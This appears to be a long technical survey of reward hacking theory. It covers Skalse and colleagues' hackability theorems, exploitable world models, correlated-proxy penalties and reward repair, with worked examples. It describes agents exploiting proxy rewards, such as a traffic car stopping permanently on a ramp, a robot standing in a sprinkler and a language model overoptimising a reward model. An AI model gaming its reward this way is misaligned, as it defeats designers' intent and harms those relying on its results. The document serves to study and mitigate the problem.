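Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all stochastic policies, two rewards can be unhackable only if one of them is constant or the two are equivalent. For example, R and 2R are equivalent because they rank every pair of policies the same way, and neither has to be constant. Summaries of this result often leave out equivalence, and even the paper's abstract mentions only the constant case.

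The other possibility is that one of the rewards is trivial, and "constant" is also slightly too narrow a word for that. In the two-state environment, applying potential shaping with Φ(left) = 0 and Φ(right) = 2 to a reward of zero everywhere gives 0 for staying left, 1 for moving from left to right, −2 for moving back and −1 for staying right. These four rewards are all different, but every policy has the value −1.

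The only useful proxies that meet this standard are therefore those equivalent to R, which Skalse and Abate's theorem describes. Such a proxy may look much simpler than R, as the shaped version of the two-state reward did, but it must contain all the information needed to rank every policy.

The numerical closeness of a proxy to R is no guide to whether it reverses any preferences. If a proxy for the two-state reward gives 3.001 instead of 3 for moving from left to right and changes nothing else, it is still equivalent to R. In the shaped version, a policy's count for that move already determines its rank, so increasing the reward for the move keeps the order.

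But a proxy that gives 2.001 instead of 2 for moving from right to left reverses a preference. "Always left" then has a proxy value of 1.0005 and a true value of 1. Another agent stays put in all but one run in ten thousand, when it switches at every step. Its true value is 1.0004, and its proxy value is almost exactly the same. The proxy therefore ranks "always left" above this agent, although its true value is lower.

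### Nearly optimal and nearly deterministic policies

Skalse and colleagues consider two ways of excluding policies that no sensible training run would produce, and their Corollary 2 shows that neither rules out the reversals. The first keeps only the ε-suboptimal policies, whose value is within ε of the maximum, for ε > 0. The second keeps only the δ-deterministic policies, which in every state take some action with probability at least δ, for δ < 1. If two non-trivial rewards are unhackable on either set, they are still equivalent on that set.

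This holds because both sets contain open sets. If a deterministic policy is changed to choose an action at random in a small fraction of cases, and this fraction is below 1 − δ, the new policy is δ-deterministic by a margin, so all policies close enough to it are also δ-deterministic. (The printed proof requires a fraction between δ and 1, which looks like a slip.) Similarly, adding a little randomness to an optimal policy lowers its value by less than ε, and small further changes keep the loss below ε.

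Two policies in the two-state environment illustrate both restrictions. The true reward is the original one, and the proxy rewards only moves from right to left. Switching at every step is optimal under both rewards.

| Policy | J̃ (maximum 1) | J (maximum 5) |
|---|---|---|
| switch, but stay left one time in ten | 0.97 | 4.72 |
| switch, but stay right one time in ten | 0.93 | 4.86 |

Both policies take their usual action at least 90% of the time and earn close to the maximum reward under either reward function, but the two functions rank them in opposite orders.

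The loss from the reversal is only 0.14 here. Whether this is typical depends on which reward defines "nearly optimal", which the formal definition by Skalse and colleagues doesn't specify. They justify the definition by saying that a good learning algorithm is unlikely to end with a low proxy reward, so they evidently mean the proxy. The corollary holds for either reward, but its practical meaning depends on which one is used.

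If all the policies are within ε of the maximum true value, any two of them differ in true value by at most ε, so choosing the worse one because of a reversal lowers true value by at most ε. A designer who knew that training would end in this set would have little reason to worry about reversals within it.

Being close to the maximum proxy value gives no such protection. The island robot with weights of −3 for land and −6.01 for water loses only 0.01 of proxy value by wading. A second robot takes the short path except in three runs per thousand, when it takes the long one. The long path scores 6 lower on the proxy, so this robot loses 0.018 on average. The proxy therefore ranks the wading robot higher, but its true value is −1, while the second robot's is 46.99. The corollary matters most for policies like these, which look almost perfect by the proxy alone.

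The result needs ε to be positive. If the set contains only policies that are exactly optimal under the proxy, they all have the same proxy value, so no two of them can form a reversal.

### A proof by gradients, and learned models of the world

Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026) proved the theorem again with calculus in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*. They looked at how the two values change when an agent adjusts its action probabilities, instead of drawing planes in the space of visit counts.

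In any environment with finitely many states and actions, J is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities. In the two-state environment, for example, the total visit count of the left state is (3 − 2q)/(2 + p − q). J therefore has a gradient wherever every action has positive probability, and the gradient points in the direction in which J rises fastest.

This example again uses the proxy that rewards only moves from right to left, and starts from the policy that picks left or right with equal probability. Increasing p raises J at a rate of 3 and J̃ at a rate of ¼. Increasing q lowers J at a rate of 1 and J̃ at a rate of ¾. Increasing both equally raises J at a rate of 2 and lowers J̃ at a rate of ½. Moving p and q from 0.5 to 0.6 takes J from 3 to 3.16 and J̃ from 0.5 to 0.44, so J and J̃ rank the two policies in opposite order.

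The same reasoning works whenever the two gradients point in different directions, because some small step then raises one value and lowers the other. In the remaining case, the gradients point the same way throughout the open set. Because the values are ratios of polynomials, this alignment must extend to every policy that gives each action positive probability. Along any path through such policies that keeps J fixed, J̃ stays fixed too. Bhamidipaty and colleagues show that any two of these policies with equal J are connected by such a path, so J̃ depends only on J and rises with it. The rewards are therefore equivalent. The proof borrows the earlier proof's lemma linking policies to visit counts, but it no longer needs both values to be linear in the same counts.

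This matters when an agent has the correct reward but plans with an inaccurate world model, a learned estimate of the transition probabilities. Bhamidipaty and colleagues call two transition models exploitable if, under the same reward, they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The argument with planes fails because a policy has different visit counts under the two models. The repair by visit counts also fails, because a stationary policy that matches a mixture under one model may not match it under the other. The gradient argument still applies, since it only requires both value functions to be ratios of polynomials. It shows that on any policy set containing an open set, two transition models are exploitable unless they are equivalent or one of them gives every policy the same value. As with rewards, considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not avoid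 this.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues also give a small environment in which even a tiny error reverses a ranking. An agent earns 1 for every step it spends in one state, and once it leaves, it earns nothing and can never return. The safe action always keeps it there, and the risky action makes it leave with some small probability, say 1 percent. The learned model swaps the two actions. With γ = 0.9, always taking the safe action is actually worth 10 and always taking the risky one about 9.17, but the model reverses these values. Every prediction in the model is off by at most one percentage point, and the reward contains no error. The loss is modest, and they also define a graded version of exploitability that ignores small reversals.

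### How strict the definition is

Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict", mainly because it is symmetric. A policy that solved climate change but left the dishes dirty would form a reversal with one that washed them well, so the existence of the first policy is enough to make the dishwashing reward hackable. But to move from the first policy to the second during training, an agent would have to find the first, and an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to discover how to solve climate change.

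Skalse and colleagues reply that the strict definition is a starting point for further theory, and that some policies with a low proxy value and a high true value matter. If such a policy is simple, training may find it early. The designers then see good behaviour and come to trust the proxy, but further optimisation makes the behaviour worse. They suggest that future work weight reversals by how likely training is to encounter them, or count only those that reduce true value by more than some threshold.

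They also stress that hackable rewards need not lead to reward hacking in practice. They cite experiments by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt in which optimising hand-built proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. The proxies in the other four settings were presumably not equivalent to the true reward either, so they would also be hackable under the theorem. Because nearly every proxy is hackable in this sense, a designer can't use the definition to predict which ones will cause trouble.

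Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object that the hackability of two rewards doesn't tell us whether the resulting policy is beneficial or harmful. To judge that, they would compare the policy with not deploying the agent. They make a similar objection to ε-value alignment, since a policy may fall well short of the optimum and still be much better than having no agent. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition, under which hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to a worse result than a chosen reference policy.

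The objection about harm is hard to answer within the original definition, because the theorem proves that a reversal exists but not how large it is. The definition classes both the proxy that gives 2.001 instead of 2 and the island robot's proxy as hackable. The first proxy's value is 0 to 0.001 higher than the true value for every policy, so a reversal can lower the true value by at most 0.001. With the island robot's proxy, a reversal lowers it by almost 48.

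## Unhackable proxies when only finitely many policies count

The impossibility result for stochastic policies assumes that the policy set contains an open set. In such a set, if the level planes of the two rewards are even slightly tilted relative to each other, the rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The policies in a finite set are separate points in the space of visit counts, so the planes can usually tilt somewhat before the ranking of any two policies changes.

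A finite environment has finitely many deterministic policies. In the two-state environment, their true values are 1 for "always left" and "stay put", 3 for "always right" and 5 for "switch". If a proxy gives a reward of r instead of 2 for moving from right to left and is otherwise correct, its values for these policies, in the same order, are r/2, 1, 3 and 3 + r. "Always left" then has a higher proxy value than "always right" only if r is above 6, and "switch" has a lower one than "always right" only if r is below 0. The proxy is therefore unhackable on the deterministic policies for any r from 0 to 6, but it is unhackable on all stochastic policies only if r = 2.

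Skalse and colleagues state in their Theorem 2 that if a finite policy set contains at least two policies with different visit counts, then for any reward R, some non-trivial reward is unhackable with R on that set but not equivalent to R. The printed statement has an exception, but the idea behind the proof is sound.

### From R to −R

If R is trivial, any non-trivial reward is an unhackable proxy, since R has no strict preferences to reverse. Otherwise, we can gradually change R into −R, which reverses every strict preference. Each policy's visit counts stay fixed, so its value also changes gradually. If one policy is better than another under R, the difference between their values starts positive and ends negative, so it must pass through zero.

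With finitely many pairs of policies, there is an earliest point at which some strict preference becomes a tie. The proof uses the reward at that point. This reward is unhackable with R because no strict preference has reversed yet, and it is not equivalent to R because at least one strict preference has become a tie.

A path from R to −R could pass through a trivial reward, where all the policies tie at once. The straight path does, because its midpoint is zero everywhere. One way to avoid this is to go straight from R to a third reward, T, and then straight to −R. If the values that T gives the policies are not just R's values multiplied by some number and shifted by a constant, neither leg contains a trivial reward. Skalse and colleagues instead claim that the trivial rewards take up too few dimensions to separate R from −R, just as a pole in the middle of a room, unlike a wall, doesn't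 stop anyone from crossing it.

For example, let the true reward for staying on the left be −0.4 instead of 0, with the other three rewards unchanged. The four policies then have values 0.4 ("always left"), 0.6 ("stay put"), 3 and 5. Let T give 2 for staying on the left and agree with R on everything else. On the first leg, only the reward for staying left rises. When it reaches 0, the values are 1, 1, 3 and 5, so "always left" and "stay put" tie and the rest of the ranking is intact. The proof stops at this reward, which is the one used in the earlier examples, because raising the reward for staying left any further would put "always left" above "stay put" and cause a reversal.

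### Policies on one line

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition that Theorem 2 needs: the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. Its Proposition 2 shows that if they all do, any two non-trivial rewards are either equivalent or hackable.

The simplest case is a set of two policies, such as "always right" and "switch". Subtracting their visit counts gives, for any reward,

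J(switch) − J(always right) = 0.5 × (left to right) + 1 × (right to left) − 1.5 × (stay right),

where each bracket stands for the reward for that move. The ranking depends only on the sign of this one number. If R makes it positive, a second reward can make it positive and agree with R, make it negative and reverse R, or make it zero and be trivial. No path from R to −R can avoid zero, and at zero the only two policies in the set are tied.

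Adding a third policy doesn't always help. The policy that stays put with probability ¾ in each state has visit counts halfway between those of "always left" and "always right", so its value under any reward is the average of theirs. If their values differ, its value lies between them, so the three policies have only two possible strict orderings, one the reverse of the other.

The original proof gives the trivial rewards one dimension too few. A reward is trivial if all policies have the same value c, but c can be any number, which adds a dimension that the proof leaves out. When the visit counts lie on a line, the trivial rewards therefore have only one dimension fewer than the space of all rewards, and they block the path. Otherwise, three of the policies supply two independent differences in visit counts. A trivial reward has to give both differences a value of zero, so the trivial rewards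 have at least two dimensions fewer than the whole space and the path can go round them. The correction calls the oversight minor, since it is easy to satisfy the condition that the visit counts don't all lie on a line. The theorem also holds for visit counts on a line when R itself is trivial.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* applies the definition of hackability to a set of just two policies, the proxy's optimal policy and a reference policy. If the true reward ranks one above the other, a non-trivial proxy is unhackable on this set only if it ranks them the same way.

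Finite policy sets guarantee less when the reward is correct but the agent's model of the transitions is wrong. The path from R to −R has no counterpart for transition models, because transition probabilities must stay between 0 and 1 and so cannot be negated. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives an environment with two states where one policy earns 1 at every step, another never earns anything, and a third earns 1 in only one of the states. The agent may start in either state, so the third policy's value lies strictly between the other two whatever the transitions are. The ranking of the three policies is therefore the same under every transition model, and no non-equivalent model exists, even though the policies' visit counts do not lie on a line.

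### Simplifications

An unhackable proxy may turn strict preferences into ties and ties into strict preferences. Skalse and colleagues define a narrower relation, simplification, which only allows turning strict preferences into ties. R̃ is a simplification of R on Π if it keeps every tie of R, reverses no strict preference, and turns at least one strict preference into a tie. They call a simplification trivial if it ties all the policies.

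For example, suppose the household robot's true reward for cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen is [1, 1.5, 2], and the proxy is [1, 1, 1], which counts clean rooms. The eight deterministic policies all have different true values, and cleaning more rooms is always better than cleaning fewer. The proxy gives every room the same reward but never ranks two policies in the opposite order to the true reward, so it is a simplification.

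If the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (true value 2.5) above cleaning only the kitchen. If the kitchen is worth 2.5, these two policies tie under the true reward and the proxy breaks the tie. The proxy is then unhackable without being a simplification.

Unlike unhackability, simplification always carries over when a designer works in several steps. A simplification of a simplification is also a simplification of the original reward, since each step preserves ties and never reverses the order of two policies. Two different simplifications of the same reward are also unhackable with each other. If one ranks π strictly above π′, the original reward must do so too, and the other simplification can at most make the two policies tie. These results don't limit how far apart the true values of tied policies may be.

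A designer usually can't choose ties one at a time. Suppose the owner decides that the attic doesn't matter when the other two rooms are clean. A reward that adds up room by room can express this only by giving the attic a value of 0, and then the attic doesn't matter in any other case either. Skalse and colleagues compare the eight policies to the corners of a cube. Tying two corners joined by an edge flattens the whole cube into a square.

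### Twelve orderings out of twenty-four

The two-state environment has similar but less obvious constraints. Four policies have 4! = 24 strict orderings, and Skalse and colleagues found by computer that rewards can produce only 12 of them. They also found that any reward that gives three of the policies equal value gives the fourth the same value.

Both findings follow from a relation between the visit counts. Adding the counts of "switch" to three times those of "stay put" gives 3, 1, 1 and 3 for the four moves. Twice the counts of "always left" plus twice those of "always right" gives the same totals. So for every reward,

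J(switch) + 3·J(stay put) = 2·J(always left) + 2·J(always right).

The original reward gives 5 + 3 on one side and 2 + 6 on the other. The multipliers add up to 4 on each side, so if three of the values equal v, the fourth must too. The relation also rules out many orderings. For instance, if "stay put" is strictly the worst policy, "switch" must be strictly the best.

The number 12 comes from treating the four policies as points, which the relation places in one plane. A reward ranks them by how far they lie in some direction across that plane. As this direction turns through a full circle, each of the six pairs of policies ties twice, at opposite directions. No two pairs tie at the same direction, so ties occur at 12 separate directions, with 12 strict orderings between them.

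Each strict ordering has one of these ties on either side, and these two ties are its only non-trivial simplifications. Take the ordering in which "always left" is worst, followed by "stay put", "always right" and "switch". A reward can tie "always left" with "stay put", or "always right" with "switch". If it ties the middle two policies at v, the relation becomes J(switch) − v = 2·(J(always left) − v), so "switch" and "always left" are both above v, both below v or both equal to v. A simplification of this ordering can't have "always left" above v or "switch" below it, so all four policies must tie.

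### A dimension test for simplifications

Theorem 3 of Skalse and colleagues is meant to say when a reward has a non-trivial simplification on a finite set. First group the policies by true value. In each group, choose one policy and subtract its visit counts from those of the others. Let k be the number of linearly independent differences this gives over all groups together, and let D be the dimension of the visit counts of the whole set. The theorem states that a non-trivial simplification exists exactly when

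k ≤ D − 2.

The reasoning resembles the proof of Theorem 2. A reward that keeps all of R's ties must assign zero to each of the k differences, which leaves D − k dimensions in which it can vary. If only one dimension is left, R can only be scaled, reversed or set to zero, and none of these gives a non-trivial simplification. If two or more are left, a path can lead from R to −R without passing through zero while keeping every tie, and the reward at the first new tie on this path is a non-trivial simplification.

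So k measures how many different kinds of tie R imposes. Many ties of the same kind may add little to k. For example, two groups of policies may both have to pass an obstacle, with a free choice of going left or right around it. If this choice changes the visit counts in the same way in both groups, it adds only one independent difference.

As printed, D is the number of linearly independent visit-count vectors. A check by hand suggests that this is one too many, and that D should be the number of linearly independent differences between those vectors (their affine dimension). The table compares the two definitions.

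| Policies and their true values | k | Printed D | Affine D | Printed test | Affine test | Non-trivial simplification? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "always right" 3, "switch" 5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | yes | no | no |
| all four: 1, 1, 3, 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | yes | no | no |
| all four: 0.4, 0.6, 3, 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 | yes | yes | yes |

In the first row, the only strict preference is between two policies, so turning it into a tie leaves a trivial reward. In the second row, "always left" and "stay put" already tie. If a new reward gives both the value v and "always right" the value v + d, then "switch" must have the value v + 2d, by the relation between the four values. A positive d keeps the ranking, a negative d reverses it, and d = 0 ties all four policies. The third row is the reward that gives −0.4 for staying left. The path in the proof simplified it by raising the −0.4 to 0.

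The readings differ because each policy's visit counts add up to 1/(1−γ). The line or plane through the policies therefore misses the origin, so the vectors from the origin to the policies span one more dimension than the line or plane does. A reward that varies only in this extra dimension gives every policy the same value, so it is trivial but not zero. The printed proof assumes that only the zero vector is trivial, which appears to be the same mistake as in Theorem 2.

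Corollary 3 has the same problem. It guarantees a non-trivial simplification for any finite set of at least two policies whose true values are all different, but the first row is a counterexample. With the affine reading, the corollary holds whenever the visit counts do not all lie on one line, because k is then 0 and D is at least 2.

### What a designer gains

These results establish that unhackable proxies exist, but the proofs start from R, which the designer doesn't know how to write down. The proxy they produce may also differ only slightly from R. If the true reward for staying left were −0.001 instead of −0.4, the path would stop after changing one entry by 0.001. The resulting proxy would be no easier to specify than R and would differ from it only in ignoring a negligible preference.

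The range for r in the two-state environment is wide largely because there are only four policies. An environment with 20 states and four actions has 4²⁰, or about a trillion, deterministic policies. Their values tend to be close together, so much smaller errors can reverse the ranking of a pair, and there are far too many pairs to check them all.

A designer also usually can't count on training to visit only deterministic policies, since learning agents often explore by taking random actions. Suppose the proxy gives a reward of 0.05 instead of 2 for moving from right to left. This is within the safe range of 0 to 6, and the proxy correctly ranks "switch" (3.05) above "always right" (3). Now suppose the agent takes the other action one time in ten in each state.

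| Policy with 10% exploration | J̃ | J |
|---|---|---|
| always right | 2.887 | 3.16 |
| switch | 2.845 | 4.60 |

The order under the proxy has changed, and choosing the policy with the higher proxy value now lowers true value by 1.44. With a fixed rate of exploration there are still only four policies, so Theorem 2 still applies. But a proxy that is unhackable on the deterministic policies may be hackable on their exploring versions. If the agent may use any nearly deterministic policy, the set of policies has volume, and the impossibility result for stochastic policies applies again.

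### Infinite sets without volume

Some policy sets are infinite but contain no open set, so neither theorem covers them. Skalse and colleagues show with small examples that such a set may or may not allow a non-trivial simplification.

Suppose an agent chooses once among three actions, A, B and C, with true values 2, 1 and 0 and proxy values 2, 1 and 1. It may either choose A or randomise between B and C with any probabilities. Every mixture of B and C has a proxy value of 1, below A's 2. The proxy is therefore a simplification on this infinite set of policies, because it discards the differences among the mixtures without reversing the order of any two policies.

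Suppose instead that the agent may either choose B or randomise between A and C. Choosing A a quarter of the time and C otherwise has a proxy value of 1.25 and a true value of 0.5. B has a value of 1 under both rewards, so the proxy ranks the mixture above B even though its true value is half of B's. This set and the previous one each consist of a single policy and a line of mixtures, and the two rewards are the same in both cases. Skalse and colleagues leave open how to tell, in general, which infinite sets without volume allow unhackable proxies.

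## Improvement on a known policy as the standard: correlated proxies

A designer often has a policy that already works tolerably well, such as ordinary human driving, a hand-written controller or a language model before reinforcement learning. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses such a reference policy to define both a good proxy and reward hacking. The proxy should resemble the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour, and optimising it counts as reward hacking if the resulting policy has a lower true value than the reference policy.

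They measure the resemblance by a correlation. Dividing a policy's visit counts by their total gives its visit shares, which add up to 1. Weight each pair of a state and an action by the reference policy's visit share, and let m and σ be the mean and standard deviation of R under these weights, and m̃ and σ̃ those of R̃. The correlation is

r = average of [(R̃ − m̃)/σ̃] × [(R − m)/σ],

with the same weights. R̃ is an r-correlated proxy if r is positive.

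Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true value than the reference policy, J(π) < J(π_ref). Laidlaw and colleagues call the proxy hackable if this happens with at least one of its optimal policies. Their definition differs from that of Skalse and colleagues because it doesn't consider reversals between other pairs of policies.

In the two-state environment, suppose the reference policy goes right from the left state 90% of the time and chooses between the two actions with equal probability in the right state. The proxy reward matches the true reward except that it gives 2.8 for staying in the left state.

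| Move | Visit share under the reference policy | R | R̃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay left | 1/24 | 0 | 2.8 |
| left to right | 9/24 | 3 | 3 |
| right to left | 7/24 | 2 | 2 |
| stay right | 7/24 | 1 | 1 |

The reference policy seldom stays on the left, so the proxy's error there barely lowers the correlation, and r is 0.80. But the proxy's optimal policy is "always left", with a proxy value of 5.2 against 5 for "switch". The true value of "always left" is 1, while the reference policy's is 4. "Always left" makes only two of the four moves, staying left and moving from right to left, and the proxy ranks these two in the wrong order. Under the visit shares of "always left", the correlation is −1.

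### Why judge a proxy by a reference policy?

The best argument for this standard is that designers seem to choose proxies in much this way. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a few autonomous cars that help regulate traffic where a ramp joins a highway. The designer wants short commutes and picks average speed as the proxy. With ordinary drivers, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But a car trained to maximise average speed stops on the ramp for good, so the highway traffic never has to let anyone merge. Average speed was a sensible proxy for the driving the designer had in mind, but it stopped tracking commute time once the car behaved in a way that human drivers hardly ever do.

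Under this standard, optimising the proxy doesn't count as hacking if the resulting policy, however mediocre, still beats the reference policy, because the designer has gained something. The definition also excludes rewards that nobody would have taken for a proxy. For example, maximising −R leads to terrible behaviour, but this isn't hacking because −R has a correlation of −1 with R and so isn't a good proxy to begin with.

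Learned rewards fit the definition too. If a reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's behaviour is at most ε times the variance of the true reward on that behaviour, its correlation with the true reward is at least 1 − ε. Ordinary supervised learning can achieve an error this low when the training data come from the reference policy.

However, the correlation compares rewards move by move, so potential shaping can change it without changing the ranking of any policies. In the two-state environment, shaping the true reward with Φ(left) = 0 and Φ(right) = −4 gives rewards of 0 for staying left, 1 for moving from left to right, 6 for moving back and 3 for staying right. The shaped reward is still a perfect proxy, but its correlation with R under the reference policy above is −0.26. A positive correlation is therefore not necessary for a proxy to be safe, and the first example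 showed that it isn't sufficient either.

### A lower bound on true improvement

What the correlation does provide is a limit on how much can go wrong when the agent stays close to the reference policy. To state it, let g be the gain in true value over the reference policy, multiplied by 1 − γ to turn it into an average per step and divided by σ. Let g̃ be the same quantity for the proxy, with σ̃ in place of σ. Let μ and μ_ref be the visit shares of the new policy and the reference policy. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence between them is

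χ² = Σ (μ − μ_ref)² / μ_ref,

where the sum runs over all pairs of a state and an action. Theorem 5.1 of Laidlaw and colleagues then states that

g ≥ [g̃ − √((1 − r²)·χ²)] / r.

To prove the bound, let Z and Z̃ be the true and proxy rewards, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. The part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain is e = Z̃ − rZ. Under the reference policy, e has mean 0 and variance 1 + r² − 2r·r = 1 − r². Under the new policy, its mean is g̃ − rg, which equals Σ e·(μ − μ_ref) because averages are linear in visit shares. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is at most √(1 − r²)·√χ². Rearranging gives the bound.

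The table applies the bound to two policies from the example. The last two columns convert the gains back to ordinary policy values.

| Policy | χ² | g̃ | √((1 − r²)·χ²) | Guaranteed change in J | Actual change in J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| switch | 0.52 | 0.465 | 0.437 | at least +0.06 | +1 |
| always left | 12.7 | 0.586 | 2.153 | at least −3.59 | −3 |

"Always left" has the larger proxy gain, but it spends three quarters of its time on a move that takes up 1/24 of the reference policy's time. "Switch" scores higher once the divergence is subtracted.

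This suggests training the agent on the proxy value minus a penalty proportional to √χ². The reference policy has a bound of 0, so a policy that maximises the bound can't have a lower true value than the reference policy. To use this guarantee, the designer must know r, or a value that r is sure to exceed. The agent must also avoid any action that the reference policy never takes in the same state, since taking one makes χ² infinite.

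The guarantee protects against loss but doesn't ensure a gain. Laidlaw and colleagues show that for every r between 0 and 1, there is an environment where some policy beats the reference policy under both rewards but the bound is never positive. A weaker correlation also lowers the largest g that the bound can guarantee, from 0.5·√χ² at r = 0.8 to about 0.05·√χ² at r = 0.1.

### Visit shares, not action probabilities

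Developers who fine-tune language models on human feedback already penalise distance from a reference policy. They usually compare the two policies' action probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty of this kind can guarantee improvement in every environment, because small changes in action probabilities can add up to large changes in where the agent spends its time.

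The proof uses a good state from which the agent can move to a bad state and never return. The proxy reverses the rewards of these two states but agrees with the true reward on two others, which keeps the correlation positive. With γ = 0.99, the reference policy leaves the good state with probability 1 percent at each step. A policy that leaves with probability 2 percent differs by only one percentage point in a single state, but its share of visits to the good state is a third lower. As γ approaches 1, the leaving probabilities in the construction shrink towards 0, while this loss stays at about a third. So however heavily the designer penalises changes in action probabilities, there is an environment of this kind where the proxy gain outweighs the penalty.

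In a simulator of patients with diabetes, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step has similar action probabilities, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

For a language model that receives one prompt and gives one response, the two kinds of divergence are equal, since no later state depends on the response. This may be why the usual penalty works well in this setting. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the distinction to matter for models trained over many turns or with tools.

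They also prefer χ² to KL because it penalizes rare behaviour more heavily. If the agent makes a move 100 times as often as the reference policy, that move adds 99 times its share of the agent's visits to χ², but about 4.6 times that share (the natural logarithm of 100) to KL.

### The experiments

Visit shares are hard to compute in large environments, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate them with a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish the agent's states and actions from the reference policy's. Its output approximates the logarithm of the ratio between the two visit shares. Training alternates between the discriminator and the agent's policy.

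They tested this method in five environments, including the traffic and glucose simulators. In a pandemic simulator, the agent sets lockdown levels and the proxy omits their political cost. In a small gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered. In the language-model task, a reward model with 70 million parameters served as the proxy and one with 8 billion as the true reward. Most of the reference policies imitated sensible behaviour, such as that of a standard model of human driving.

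The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with the best penalty strength for each method. Traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL on action probabilities | χ² on visit shares | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
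| glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In every environment, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, and optimising the proxy without a penalty led to a worse result than the reference policy. The definition therefore fits these cases, but most of them were already known examples of reward hacking, so they don't test how well the definition would classify unfamiliar proxies.

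Policies trained with the χ² penalty on visit shares beat the reference policy in every setting. In traffic and glucose, they closed more than four fifths of the gap between the reference policy and an agent trained on the true reward, but in the pandemic simulator they closed only about a ninth. The gain was also small for language models, where a separate judge model rated the χ²-trained model's responses above the reference model's 52.8 percent of the time in the median run, compared with 51.5 percent for models trained with KL. One of the five KL runs fell to 11.9 percent, while every χ² run stayed above 51 percent.

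These results somewhat overstate how well the penalty would work in practice, because the researchers used the true reward to choose its strength, and a designer with only a proxy can't do that. The choice can matter a great deal. In traffic, a penalty at a quarter of the best strength gave a true reward of −54.35 thousand, almost as bad as no penalty.

### Planning for the worst correlated reward

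Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same definition but consider every true reward that has correlation r with the given proxy. They train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst of these rewards. For a given policy, the worst case works out as

g = r·g̃ − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − g̃²).

For "always left" in the example, this corresponds to a change in true value of −3.02, much closer to the actual −3 than the earlier bound of −3.59. The newer formula measures the possible loss more accurately, but it doesn't show any additional policy to be an improvement, because both formulas are positive exactly when g̃ exceeds √((1 − r²)·χ²).

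Neither formula is useful for moves that the reference policy never makes. The correlation does not constrain the true reward there, so the worst case is arbitrarily bad. Liu and colleagues found that agents trained with the earlier method still made such moves, because the discriminator was trained too little to recognise them. Training the discriminator more thoroughly made these moves much rarer in several environments and improved the worst-case results.

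In experiments in the same five environments, the new method had better worst-case returns than the earlier one and comparable true rewards. The experiments also compared the two methods on 1,000 possible true rewards drawn at each of several correlation levels in the traffic and pandemic simulators, and the new method had a higher average and less variation at most levels. However, the worst-case figures leave out runs with moves that the reference policy never makes, where the danger is greatest.

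They have no principled way of choosing r either. They tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. This method avoids using the true reward, but it doesn't establish that the true reward has that correlation with the proxy.

### Repairing the proxy with comparisons

A penalty leaves the faulty proxy unchanged and keeps the agent away from its faults. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses the reference policy to find and correct those faults. The method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, adds a learned correction to the proxy reward for each transition. In every round, an agent trains on the corrected proxy, and a person compares its runs with runs of the reference policy. The method then fits the correction to all the preferences collected so far.

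Many corrections would fit the same preferences, so the method favours small ones that lower rewards. If the original proxy ranked a pair of runs correctly, the fitting procedure discourages corrections on either run. If the proxy ranked them wrongly, the procedure discourages corrections only on the better run, so the worse run's reward has to fall. The reasoning is that most harmful errors in hand-written proxies give too much reward to bad behaviour.

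Suppose an agent chooses once among four actions, and the reference policy always picks C.

| Action | R | Original R̃ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 3 |

The agent first picks A. The person prefers C, so the correction lowers A's reward below 2. The agent now picks D, which both the person and the proxy prefer to C, so no further correction is needed. One correction has moved the agent from the worst action to the second best. But the agent never discovers B, the best action, because neither policy takes it. If returns are linear in known features, a variant with extra exploration has cumulative regret that grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. The main experiments did not use this variant.

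Theorem 4.3 covers the version without extra exploration. If the corrected proxy's optimal policy is the same in two successive rounds, that policy's true value is at least that of the reference policy. The main assumptions are that the person compares every possible run of one policy with every possible run of the other, makes no mistakes, and judges each run by its regret, the total value lost through bad decisions. The corrected proxy must also agree with all of these judgements.

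The proof starts from the fact that every run of the corrected proxy's optimal policy has zero regret under that proxy, so no run of the reference policy can have less. The person's judgements agree with the corrected proxy on every pair, so no run of the reference policy has less true regret than a run of the optimal policy either. Averaging over runs shows that the optimal policy's expected true regret is no higher than the reference policy's.

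The theorem doesn't guarantee that the policy ever settles. But the method keeps its old preferences, so the same proof works whenever the agent returns to a policy from any earlier round. An agent that always picks a deterministic policy in a finite environment must eventually return to one, although the number of rounds could be enormous.

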